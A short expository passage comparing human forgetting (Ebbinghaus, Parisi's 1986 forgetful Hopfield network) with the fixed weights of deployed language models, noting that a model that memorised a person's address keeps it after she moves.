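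People also forget without being asked to. Ebbinghaus had lost about two thirds of the benefit of his first learning by the next day, even though he was trying to remember. Networks can be built to forget too. Parisi (1986), in *A memory which forgets*, limited the strength of each connection in Hopfield's network, so that new patterns gradually replaced old ones. The weights of a deployed language model don't fade, because they stay fixed until someone trains or edits them. A model that has memorised a woman's address will still hold it a few years after she moves, when her former neighbour may have forgotten it.
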